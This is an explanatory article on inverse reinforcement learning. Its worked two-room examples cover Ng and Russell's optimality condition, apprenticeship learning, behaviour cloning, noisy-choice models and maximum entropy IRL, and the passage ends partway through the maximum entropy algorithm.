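# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring rewards from demonstrations, and combining this with evolutionary search

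## What inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward, a number that scores each situation or action, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible over time. IRL instead starts with recorded behaviour and a model of the environment, and looks for a reward under which that behaviour makes sense.

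Researchers are interested in inferring rewards largely because rewards are hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer might give +1 for every action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic, but this leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and each addition needs tuning against the others. Recordings of human drivers merging are much easier to get. The survey also describes a well-known early success in which researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that a team working with Google Maps data fitted a reward with 360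 million parameters to 110 million trips, and that the routes it produced were 16–24% better on the team's global measure of quality.

A smaller body of work combines IRL with evolutionary search, which improves a pool of candidates through random variation and selection. In this work, the candidates may be rewards, the code that computes them, or the behaviour itself.

### Origins

Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace inverse reinforcement learning to 1964, when Kalman posed the "inverse optimal control" problem (find the cost that a given controller minimises) and solved it for systems with a single input. In 1998 Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning as determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical surroundings. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement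 learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Russell, gave the first treatment in the formal framework that the field still uses. It characterised the full set of rewards for which a given behaviour is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. Two of the algorithms need the agent's complete decision rule, and the third works from a finite set of observed runs.

Ng and Russell named two uses for inverse reinforcement learning. The first is explaining the behaviour of people and animals. Their reward functions can't be observed directly, so a scientist who wants to model how they weigh effort against time, for example, has to infer the weights. The second is teaching machines by example, with the inferred reward as an intermediate step towards skilled behaviour. The inferred reward has to be correct for the first use, but it doesn't have to be for the second. A helicopter that learns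 to fly well has served its purpose even if the inferred reward differs from the pilot's real preferences.

Economists had by then been working for over a decade on nearly the same problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields have converged on closely related mathematics. Economists wanted to recover people's preferences in order to predict their behaviour. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that nobody could tell directly from past data what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues instead used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what they value, then computed how the same owners would behave under other tax rates.

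### The formal setting

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choice with a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An IRL problem is an MDP with the reward missing, plus either the expert's policy or, more often, demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions.

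The return is the discounted sum of rewards along one run, $R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots$ The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from starting in state $s$ and following $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

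An optimal policy has the highest attainable value in every state, and in each state it picks an action with the highest action-value.

One more quantity matters a good deal in IRL. The occupancy measure records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

$$\rho^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

The expected return is then the sum of $\rho^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$ over all states and actions. This separates the behaviour (the occupancies) from the preferences (the rewards), so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under any reward, even an unknown one.

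A world with two rooms, A and B, illustrates these definitions. The agent can "stay" in its current room or "move" to the other, and both actions always succeed. The reward depends only on the agent's current room, so it consists of two numbers, $R(A)$ and $R(B)$. The discount factor is 0.9. The expert moves from A to B and then stays there.

In room B the expert collects $R(B)$ now and faces the same situation one step later, so $V(B) = R(B) + 0.9\,V(B)$, which gives

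$$V(B) = 10\,R(B).$$

From room A the expert collects $R(A)$ once and continues from B:

$$V(A) = R(A) + 0.9 \times 10\,R(B) = R(A) + 9\,R(B).$$

The coefficients are the occupancies, meaning the discounted number of steps the expert spends in each state. An expert who starts in A spends one step there and then $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 9$ discounted steps in B. If $R(A)=0$ and $R(B)=1$, the values of A and B are 9 and 10. Staying in A for one extra step before moving has an action-value of $0 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, which is 0.9 less than moving immediately. The IRL problem is to infer $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ from the fact that the expert moves when in A and stays when in B.

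### Copying the behaviour instead

Behaviour cloning is a more direct way to learn from an expert. It fits a policy by supervised learning, using each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct answer. It infers no reward and needs no model of the environment. In the two-room world, behaviour cloning produces a policy table with two entries. IRL returns two numbers that define the reward, and a planner then uses them to derive the table.

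Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate the difference with a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's example routes. A clone learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but has no example to follow at an intersection the expert never visited. A robot that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan routes through streets the expert never used.

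Cloning's mistakes can also compound. A supervised learner's test cases normally come from the same source as its training data, but a policy's actions determine which states it meets next. One wrong action can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples and is more likely to err again. Suppose a clone errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step while on the expert's path and, in the worst case, never recovers. A mistake at the first of $T$ steps spoils all $T$, a mistake at the second spoils $T-1$, and so on, so the expected number of bad steps is about $\varepsilon T^2/2$. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that is about five bad steps, compared with 0.1 if each mistake spoiled only one step. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a bound on the error that grows with the square of the task's length.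 A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced a remedy called DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in the states the learner reached, and the learner is retrained with those answers added to the data. The error then grows only linearly with the task's length, provided the expert can recover from a single bad action with little further loss, but the expert has to remain available during training.

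The severity of the problem depends on the setting. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a clone trained with the logarithmic loss (a penalty on giving the expert's actions low probability) can need no more demonstrations for long tasks than for short ones, if the total reward per run stays within a fixed range and the class of candidate policies is not too complex. Their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with this. The problem can be worse for robots with continuous controls. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed systems in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the systems damp out disturbances. More elaborate policies, such as ones that commit to several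 actions at a time, can avoid this exponential growth.

That result covers every method that learns from expert data alone, and Simchowitz and colleagues explicitly include IRL without further interaction with the environment. So inferring a reward does not by itself prevent compounding errors. Knowing the dynamics or practising in the environment helps, and IRL can use either because a reward gives the learner something to optimise in states the demonstrations don't cover.

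The other argument for rewards is that they may carry over to a new environment. Arora and Doshi report Russell's argument that even a small change in the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable while leaving the reward as valid as before. As an extreme example, suppose the two actions in the two-room world swap effects, so that "stay" changes rooms and "move" does nothing. Let $R(A)=0$ and $R(B)=1$. A clone that starts in A keeps choosing "move", so it never leaves A and earns nothing. A learner that has the reward and knows about the swap chooses "stay" once, then "move" forever, and earns 9. But this works only if the learner has found a suitable reward. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and some of them lead to different actions once the dynamics change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposes that the learner choose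 several sets of dynamics and watch the expert act under each.

### Three goals that are easy to confuse

A researcher may use IRL for any of three goals, and success at one is often weak evidence of success at the others.

The least demanding goal is imitation, which means finding a policy that does about as well as the expert in the same environment. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm gets close to the expert's performance, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Imitation should be judged by performance, because the share of actions that match the expert's can be badly misleading. A 100-step recording of the two-room expert, starting in room A, contains one "move" and 99 "stays". A policy that always stays matches 99% of those actions but never reaches room B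 from room A.

The second goal is a reward that works for training. The natural test is to train a new policy from scratch on the recovered reward and see how well it does at the task. Arora and Doshi describe a suitable measure called inverse learning error. It is the difference in value between the expert's policy and the policy that is optimal for the recovered reward, with both values measured under the true reward. They advise against comparing the recovered and true rewards number by number, since multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Computing inverse learning error requires the true reward, so researchers can do it only in test problems where they wrote that reward themselves.

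Identifying what the demonstrator wanted is harder still. In the two-room world, $R(A)=0$ with $R(B)=1$ and $R(A)=0$ with $R(B)=100$ produce the same behaviour, and either will train a good policy. But if going through the door carries a reward penalty of 20, the two lead to different choices. An agent with the first reward stays in A, because the 9 it would gain from B is less than the penalty, while an agent with the second goes to B and comes out 880 ahead. A reward that reproduces the original behaviour is therefore not enough for someone who needs to know what the expert would do under the penalty, as the economists needed to know what Danish drivers would do under a different tax. Success means correctly predicting the demonstrator's choices under conditions absent from the data, and for a human demonstrator there is no known true reward to check against.

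### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search is a general optimisation method modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each a score, called its fitness. The fitter candidates become the parents of the next generation. Mutation makes small random changes to a parent, and recombination builds a new candidate from parts of two parents. The method needs only the scores, not derivatives, so the candidates can be lists of numbers, neural network weights or program code. In the two-room world, the population might be fifty pairs $(R(A), R(B))$. Mutation adds a little noise to a pair, and recombination takes $R(A)$ from one parent and $R(B)$ from another. To score a pair, the program computes the optimal policy for it and counts the rooms in which that policy agrees with the expert's. Every pair with $R(B)$ above $R(A)$ scores two out of two and every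 pair with $R(A)$ above $R(B)$ scores zero, so selection quickly fills the population with rewards that reproduce the expert's behaviour. However, selection does not favour $(0, 1)$ over $(0, 100)$, because both have the same fitness.

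## Finding a reward that makes the demonstrator optimal

In the two-room world, a population of random guesses soon yields rewards that reproduce the expert's behaviour. Larger problems need a more systematic method. When the set of states is finite and the dynamics are known, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives an exact test of whether a reward makes the expert optimal. The test is a set of linear inequalities, so standard optimisation software can search all the rewards that pass it.

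### The optimality condition

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a vector $R$ with one entry per state. Let $P_E$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ lists the probabilities of the next state when the expert acts in $s$. Let $P_a$ be the same matrix for an agent that takes action $a$ everywhere. The expert's value in each state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever it goes next (a Bellman equation), which in matrix form is

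$$V = R + \gamma P_E V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix holds occupancies: its entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the discounted number of steps that an expert starting in $s$ spends in $s'$.

Now let the agent depart from the expert's policy once, by taking action $a$ in state $s$, and follow the expert afterwards. It collects $R(s)$ either way, so only the value of the next state matters. The departure doesn't pay if $P_E V$ is at least $P_a V$ in that state. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition, which must hold in every state and for every other action $a$:

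$$(P_E - P_a)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

To check that the demonstrator's policy is optimal under a given reward, it is enough to consider departures from it that last a single action. Gammelli and colleagues explain that if choosing the best single action in each state brings no improvement, the policy's value already satisfies the equation that defines the optimal value, so longer departures can't improve on the policy either.

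In the two-room world, the expert heads for B from either room, and the alternative always leads to A. With the rooms in the order A, B, each row of $P_E - P_a$ for the alternative action is $(-1, 1)$. The values worked out earlier, $V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B)$ and $V(B) = 10R(B)$, supply the inverse matrix:

$$(-1,\ 1)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} R(A) \\ R(B) \end{pmatrix} = R(B) - R(A) \ge 0.$$

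So the expert's behaviour shows that B is at least as rewarding as A, and nothing more.

The zero reward passes the test for every policy, because any matrix times zero is zero, so it explains nothing. Any other constant reward also passes, since an agent that earns the same everywhere has no reason to prefer one action to another. For some behaviour, constant rewards are the only solutions. Suppose the demonstrator paces back and forth, choosing "move" in both rooms. Moving out of A requires $V(B) \ge V(A)$ and moving out of B requires $V(A) \ge V(B)$, so $R(A) = R(B)$. If rewards depend only on the state, the pacer must be indifferent between actions, although a reward for moving would explain the pacing. The condition tests one candidate reward at a time. A later formula by Metelli and colleagues generates all the rewards that pass, and *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*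 (2022) adapts it to tasks of fixed length.

### Choosing one reward with a linear program

Ng and Russell needed a rule for picking one reward from this set. They preferred rewards that make the expert's action clearly better than the next best one, and they preferred small, simple rewards. Their program chooses $R$ to maximise

$$\sum_s \min_{a}\big[(P_E - P_a)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1}R\big](s) \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|,$$

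where the minimum runs over the actions the expert does not take in $s$. The reward must satisfy the optimality condition, and no entry may exceed a bound $R_{\max}$ in size. Without the bound, doubling a reward would double the gap, and the program could go on doubling forever. The penalty $\lambda$ pushes entries towards zero, so the result tends to reward only a few states.

In the two-room world the gap is $R(B) - R(A)$ in each room, so with $R_{\max} = 1$ the program maximises

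$$2\,(R(B) - R(A)) - \lambda\,(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).$$

Starting from zero, each unit added to $R(B)$ or subtracted from $R(A)$ changes the objective by $2 - \lambda$. The program therefore returns the bounds, $R(A) = -1$ and $R(B) = 1$, if $\lambda$ is below 2, and the zero reward if $\lambda$ is above 2. From the same expert behaviour, a researcher who sets $\lambda$ to 1.9 concludes that the expert strongly prefers B, while one who sets it to 2.1 gets a reward under which the expert has no preference.

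The bound matters just as much when the reward is used for prediction. If the door again carries a penalty of 20, going to B instead of staying in A forever gains $9\,(R(B) - R(A))$ before the penalty. With a bound of 1, the recovered reward makes this gain 18, which implies that the expert would stay in A. With a bound of 2 (and $\lambda$ still below 2), the same program applied to the same behaviour makes the gain 36, which implies that the expert would go to B despite the penalty.

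The program also assumes exact knowledge of the dynamics. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) studies the case where the transition probabilities must be estimated from data. The original program accepts a gap of zero, so a reward that barely passes under the estimated dynamics can fail under the true ones. Komanduru and Honorio instead require a gap of at least 1 for every action the expert avoids, and choose the smallest reward that achieves it. They proved that this works if some reward makes the expert strictly better than every alternative and there is enough data. The number of samples sufficient for this grows roughly with the square of the number of states, and with the inverse square of the gap that a reward of fixed total size can achieve.

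Once the new program had that many samples, its reward made the expert optimal under the true dynamics in almost every trial of their experiments. The original program did much worse. The experiments used thirty randomly generated problems with five states and five actions, and thirty more with seven of each. These problems were tiny, and the discount factor was 0.1, so the agents hardly looked beyond the next step. The stricter program rules out the zero reward, but it doesn't determine which reward is right. In the two-room world, $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ all have a gap of 1 and a total size of 1, so the program can't choose among them.

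### Features and sampled trajectories

A table with one reward per state is hopeless for driving a car, where the state includes every position and speed. Ng and Russell therefore also wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features:

$$R(s) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i(s).$$

A feature might be the car's speed or an indicator that it is in the right-hand lane. Only the weights $\alpha_i$ are unknown. The features can be complicated functions of the state, so the designer can put any nonlinearity in them and still have a linear program. According to *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), this is one of several reasons Ng and Russell chose a reward that is linear in the features. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, still makes this assumption. The designer has to choose the features carefully, since a learner can't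 infer that a driver cares about cyclists if no feature represents them.

Linear features also make it possible to work from recordings when the expert's full policy is unknown. A policy's value is then a sum of its discounted feature totals, with the same weights as in the reward, and averaging over runs gives an estimate of those totals. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes a loop that starts by comparing the expert with one randomly chosen policy. A linear program picks weights, within bounds, that make the expert's estimated value exceed the alternatives' by as much as possible. A reinforcement learning algorithm then finds the best policy for those weights. This policy may score well without behaving like the expert, so it joins the alternatives, and the next round looks for weights that favor the expert over it too.

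### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng kept this loop but aimed it at a different target. They wanted a policy that performs as well as the expert, and they treated the reward as a means of finding one. Their central quantity is the vector of feature expectations,

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big],$$

which lists the expected discounted total of each feature under policy $\pi$. If the true reward is $w^* \cdot \phi(s)$ for some unknown weights $w^*$, the policy's expected return is $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. With one indicator feature per room, the two-room expert starting in A has $\mu_E = (1, 9)$.

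The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weight vector $w$, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$.
3. If $t$ is at most a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi$, compute its feature expectations, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

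Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step. Limiting the length of $w$ turns the linear program into a quadratic one, the same problem that a support vector machine solves to separate two groups of points with the widest possible gap. Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler "projection" version that needs no quadratic programming solver. It tracks a point $\bar\mu$, which starts at the first policy's feature expectations. The next weight vector is $\mu_E - \bar\mu$, which points from $\bar\mu$ to the expert's feature expectations. After finding the best policy for those weights, the algorithm moves $\bar\mu$ to the point closest to $\mu_E$ on the line through $\bar\mu$ and the new policy's feature expectations. It stops when the distance between $\bar\mu$ and $\mu_E$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

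When the loop stops, the algorithm has a collection of policies in which, for any weights of length at most 1, at least one policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert. The designer can choose among them and needs to inspect at most $k+1$, where $k$ is the number of features. Alternatively, the algorithm can mix policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout. The feature expectations of a mixture are the weighted average of its members', so the algorithm can choose the probabilities that bring the mixture closest to $\mu_E$.

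### Why the true reward isn't needed

The guarantee takes one line. If a policy $\tilde\pi$ has feature expectations within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, and the sizes of the true weights add up to at most 1, then

$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w^*\|\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\| \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The inequality holds for every permitted $w^*$, so the learner doesn't have to know which one is right. The expert doesn't have to be optimal either, because Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise a reward of this form.

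Suppose the demonstrator in the two-room world waits in A for one extra step, then moves to B and stays, which gives $\mu_E = (1.9,\ 8.1)$. Under Ng and Russell's condition, this recording would imply that the demonstrator is indifferent between staying and moving, because it did both when in A (the next section takes up methods that allow for mistakes). The projection algorithm can still match this demonstrator. If it starts with the policy that never leaves A, whose feature expectations are $(10, 0)$, the first weights are $(-8.1,\ 8.1)$. The best policy for these weights moves to B at once, giving $(1, 9)$. On the line between the two policies, the closest point to the demonstrator is $(1.9,\ 8.1)$, which corresponds to moving at once in 90% of runs and never leaving A in the other 10%. The distance to the demonstrator is now zero, so the algorithm stops.

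This mixture earns exactly the demonstrator's expected return under every pair of room rewards. But it never behaves like the demonstrator, who always reaches B and never goes there immediately. The algorithm also fails to learn a useful reward, because its last weight vector is $\mu_E - \bar\mu = (0, 0)$, the zero reward that Ng and Russell were trying to avoid.

*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) showed how to convert any mixture of policies into a single policy with the same expected return. The method averages the occupancy measures of the policies in the mixture, then uses the result to calculate how often the single policy should take each action in each state. In this example, the single policy leaves A with probability $0.9/1.9$, about 47%, at every step, and its occupancies are still 1.9 and 8.1.

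Abbeel and Ng also bounded the work involved. The number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and with the inverse square of both $\varepsilon$ and $1-\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it suffices to observe

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. For two features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 1 (in a world where the best possible return is 10) and 95% confidence, that is about 1,750. This is a worst-case figure, and their experiments needed far fewer.

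The guarantee assumes a bound on the true weights, and *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) argues that it therefore holds only if the designer has scaled the features correctly. Suppose the feature for room B takes the value 0.01 instead of 1. A true reward of 1 for being in B then needs a weight of 100, so a mismatch of only 0.05 in that feature lowers the return by 5 units. The effect of missing features is more predictable. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the learner's loss grows in proportion to the largest error in that approximation.

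### The gridworld and driving experiments

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. A few regions carried a reward, and each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The algorithm needed only a handful of recorded runs to approach the expert's performance. A simpler method, which copied the expert's action in familiar states and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more. The algorithm had an advantage in this comparison because it had an exact model of the environment and features that aligned with the rewarded regions. The results do show that good features help, since the algorithm did better still when it was given in advance the regions that mattered.

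In the driving experiment, a car travelled along a simulated highway at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic. The learner could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Its 15 features recorded which of these five positions the car was in and the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, producing one recording of 1,200 time steps per style. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each recording, and the researchers then picked a policy by inspection.

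Some of the driving styles were deliberately terrible. "Nice" avoids collisions and prefers lanes further to the right, and "nasty" hits as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" leaves the road to avoid cars in the right lane, while "right lane nasty" drives off the road and returns to hit them. "Middle lane" stays in the middle and ignores other cars. The table gives Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations as shares of time, and the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the chosen policy.

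| Style | Colliding: driver | Colliding: learner | Right lane: driver | Right lane: learner | Collision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | 59.8% | 60.4% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | 47.0% | 57.6% | +0.234 |
| Right lane nice | 0% | 0% | 70.6% | 74.5% | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | 29.1% | 26.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% | +0.009 |

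The learner reproduced all five styles recognisably, although its nasty driver spent noticeably more time in the right lane than the human did. The collision weights have sensible signs, negative for the careful drivers and positive for the aggressive ones. The middle-lane driver's collision weight is close to zero, compared with 0.81 for the middle lane, which fits someone who doesn't care about other cars. However, the theory gives no guarantees about these weights. There was also no true reward to score the policies against, so the evidence for success is the similarity of the feature expectations and the researchers' own judgement of the videos.

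### Faster algorithms, and outperforming the demonstrator

Later work greatly reduced the number of rounds the loop needs. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) identifies the projection method as a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard way to find the nearest point in a set too complicated to write down. This set contains the feature expectations of every possible policy and mixture, and each call to reinforcement learning finds one of its corners. In the original method, poor policies from early rounds stay in the mixture and slow progress. Zahavy and colleagues added steps that remove them, so the number of rounds grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

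Syed and colleagues removed the loop by solving a single linear program with the occupancies as unknowns. Its constraints require the discounted visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Their method ran up to a hundred times faster than an earlier iterative method by Syed and Schapire.

Their program also has a more ambitious goal, taken from that earlier method. If the designer knows that every feature is desirable, and so no weight is negative, the learner can look for the policy that beats the demonstrator by the largest possible margin on the feature where it compares least well. Such a policy does at least as well as the demonstrator whatever the weights are, and sometimes much better. In the example of the hesitant demonstrator, if the only feature is time spent in B, Abbeel and Ng's closest mixture matches the demonstrator's 8.1. Given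 that time in B is good, the program of Syed and colleagues finds a policy that moves at once and earns 9.

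## Inferring rewards from imperfect demonstrators

If a method assumes optimal behaviour, one extra step in room A makes the demonstrator look indifferent between the two rooms, however long it then stays in B. Real recordings contain many such steps, because people make mistakes and act on limited information, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The researcher's model of the environment is also incomplete, so a driver avoiding roadworks that aren't on the map looks irrational. Some methods look for a reward that makes the recorded behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these methods do badly when no such reward exists.

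The usual remedy is to change the behavioural model, the assumption that links a demonstrator's reward to its behaviour. The two most common models are noisy. They give every action some probability, so a mistake becomes weak evidence about the reward instead of proof that the demonstrator is indifferent.

### Two models of noisy choice

Boltzmann rationality makes an action exponentially more likely the higher its value:

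$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

Here $Q^*$ is the action-value function of an optimal policy, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches optimality. The softmax function turns the action values into probabilities.

Maximum causal entropy instead changes what the demonstrator is trying to achieve. The demonstrator maximises

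$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big], \qquad H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when the demonstrator always takes the same action in a state, and highest when it takes all actions equally often. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much reward it will give up for randomness. The best policy for this objective follows from the "soft" Bellman equations:

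$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{\text{soft}}(s'),$$

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp\!\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\big), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\big((Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V_{\text{soft}}(s))/\alpha\big).$$

These are the standard equations for an optimal policy, but with a smooth maximum instead of the ordinary one. The smooth maximum approaches the ordinary maximum as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero.

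The two models differ in how the demonstrator values the future. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator can make mistakes at any step, but it values each action as if it would act perfectly from the next step on. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator takes its later randomness into account. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a choice between a direct train and a route that is slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection. An optimal traveller may choose the connections, while one who expects to make mistakes may prefer the direct train.

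Under maximum causal entropy, having options also adds value, since a state with $n$ equally good actions is worth $\alpha \log n$ more than a state with only one of them. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes between two places. One route branches off at the first junction, and the other two share a road before they split. The Boltzmann model gives the first route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, and these probabilities change for the return journey. The entropy model (with $\alpha = 1$) gives each route a probability of one third in both directions. Ziebart and colleagues consider the unequal probabilities a flaw in the Boltzmann model, in which the most rewarding route need not be the most probable. However, the entropy model oddly predicts that splitting one route into two nearly identical variants will lead more people to go that way.

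### What the noise reveals

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-room world chooses the action that leads to B 90% of the time, whichever room it is in. Both rooms offer the same two destinations, so everything after the current reward cancels out and $V_{\text{soft}}(B) - V_{\text{soft}}(A) = R(B) - R(A)$. The policy formula then gives

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \frac{0.9\,(R(B) - R(A))}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R(B) - R(A) = \frac{\alpha \ln 9}{0.9}.$$

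With an entropy weight of 1, the gap is about 2.44. The optimal expert's behaviour showed only that B is at least as rewarding as A, so the mistakes have added information. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the more general point that a suitably random expert also reveals how the actions compare, while one who always takes the best action reveals only which action is best.

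With an entropy weight of 2, though, the same behaviour implies a gap of about 4.88. The two explanations fit the data equally well, because noise reveals the size of a preference only relative to an assumed noise level. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of the rewards that fit a policy $\pi$:

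$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + f(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) f(s'),$$

where $f$ can be any function of the state (a later section deals with that freedom). The behaviour enters only through $\log\pi$, and the assumed weight multiplies it. The Boltzmann model has the same problem. In the two-room world it even gives the same gaps, with $\beta = 1/\alpha$.

The choice of weight affects predictions when conditions change. If the door again carries a penalty of 20, the soft Bellman equations with a weight of 1 and a gap of 2.44 predict that a demonstrator in A has a 28% chance of going through it at each step. With a weight of 2 and a gap of 4.88, they predict a 71% chance.

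### Maximum entropy IRL, step by step

Ziebart and colleagues started from a gap in Abbeel and Ng's method. Many mixtures of policies match an imperfect demonstrator's feature totals, and the method gives no reason to prefer one of them. They proposed choosing the probability distribution over whole paths that matches the totals and otherwise has the highest possible entropy, so that it shows no preference the data don't require. In a deterministic world, that distribution is

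$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f(\tau))}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $f(\tau)$ adds up the features along path $\tau$, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely.

The method picks the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. If $\tilde f$ is the average feature total of the demonstrations, the average log-likelihood and its gradient are

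$$L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta), \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta) f(\tau).$$

The gradient is the demonstrator's feature totals minus the totals expected under the current weights. If the demonstrator drives more motorway miles than expected, the weight on motorways goes up. In a deterministic world, the likelihood has a single peak, where the totals match. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee therefore applies to the resulting policy, which is a single stochastic policy instead of a mixture of policies.

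The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so the program can't list them to compute the second term. It uses two passes over the states:

1. Working backwards from the end of the path, compute $Z(s,a) = \exp(\theta\cdot\phi(s))\,Z(s')$ for each action, where $s'$ is the state it leads to, and $Z(s) = \sum_a Z(s,a)$ for each state.
2. Set the probability of each action to $Z(s,a)/Z(s)$.
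3. Working forwards from the starting state, use these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state.
4. Multiply the visits by the state's features and add them up to get the model's totals, then adjust the weights and repeat.

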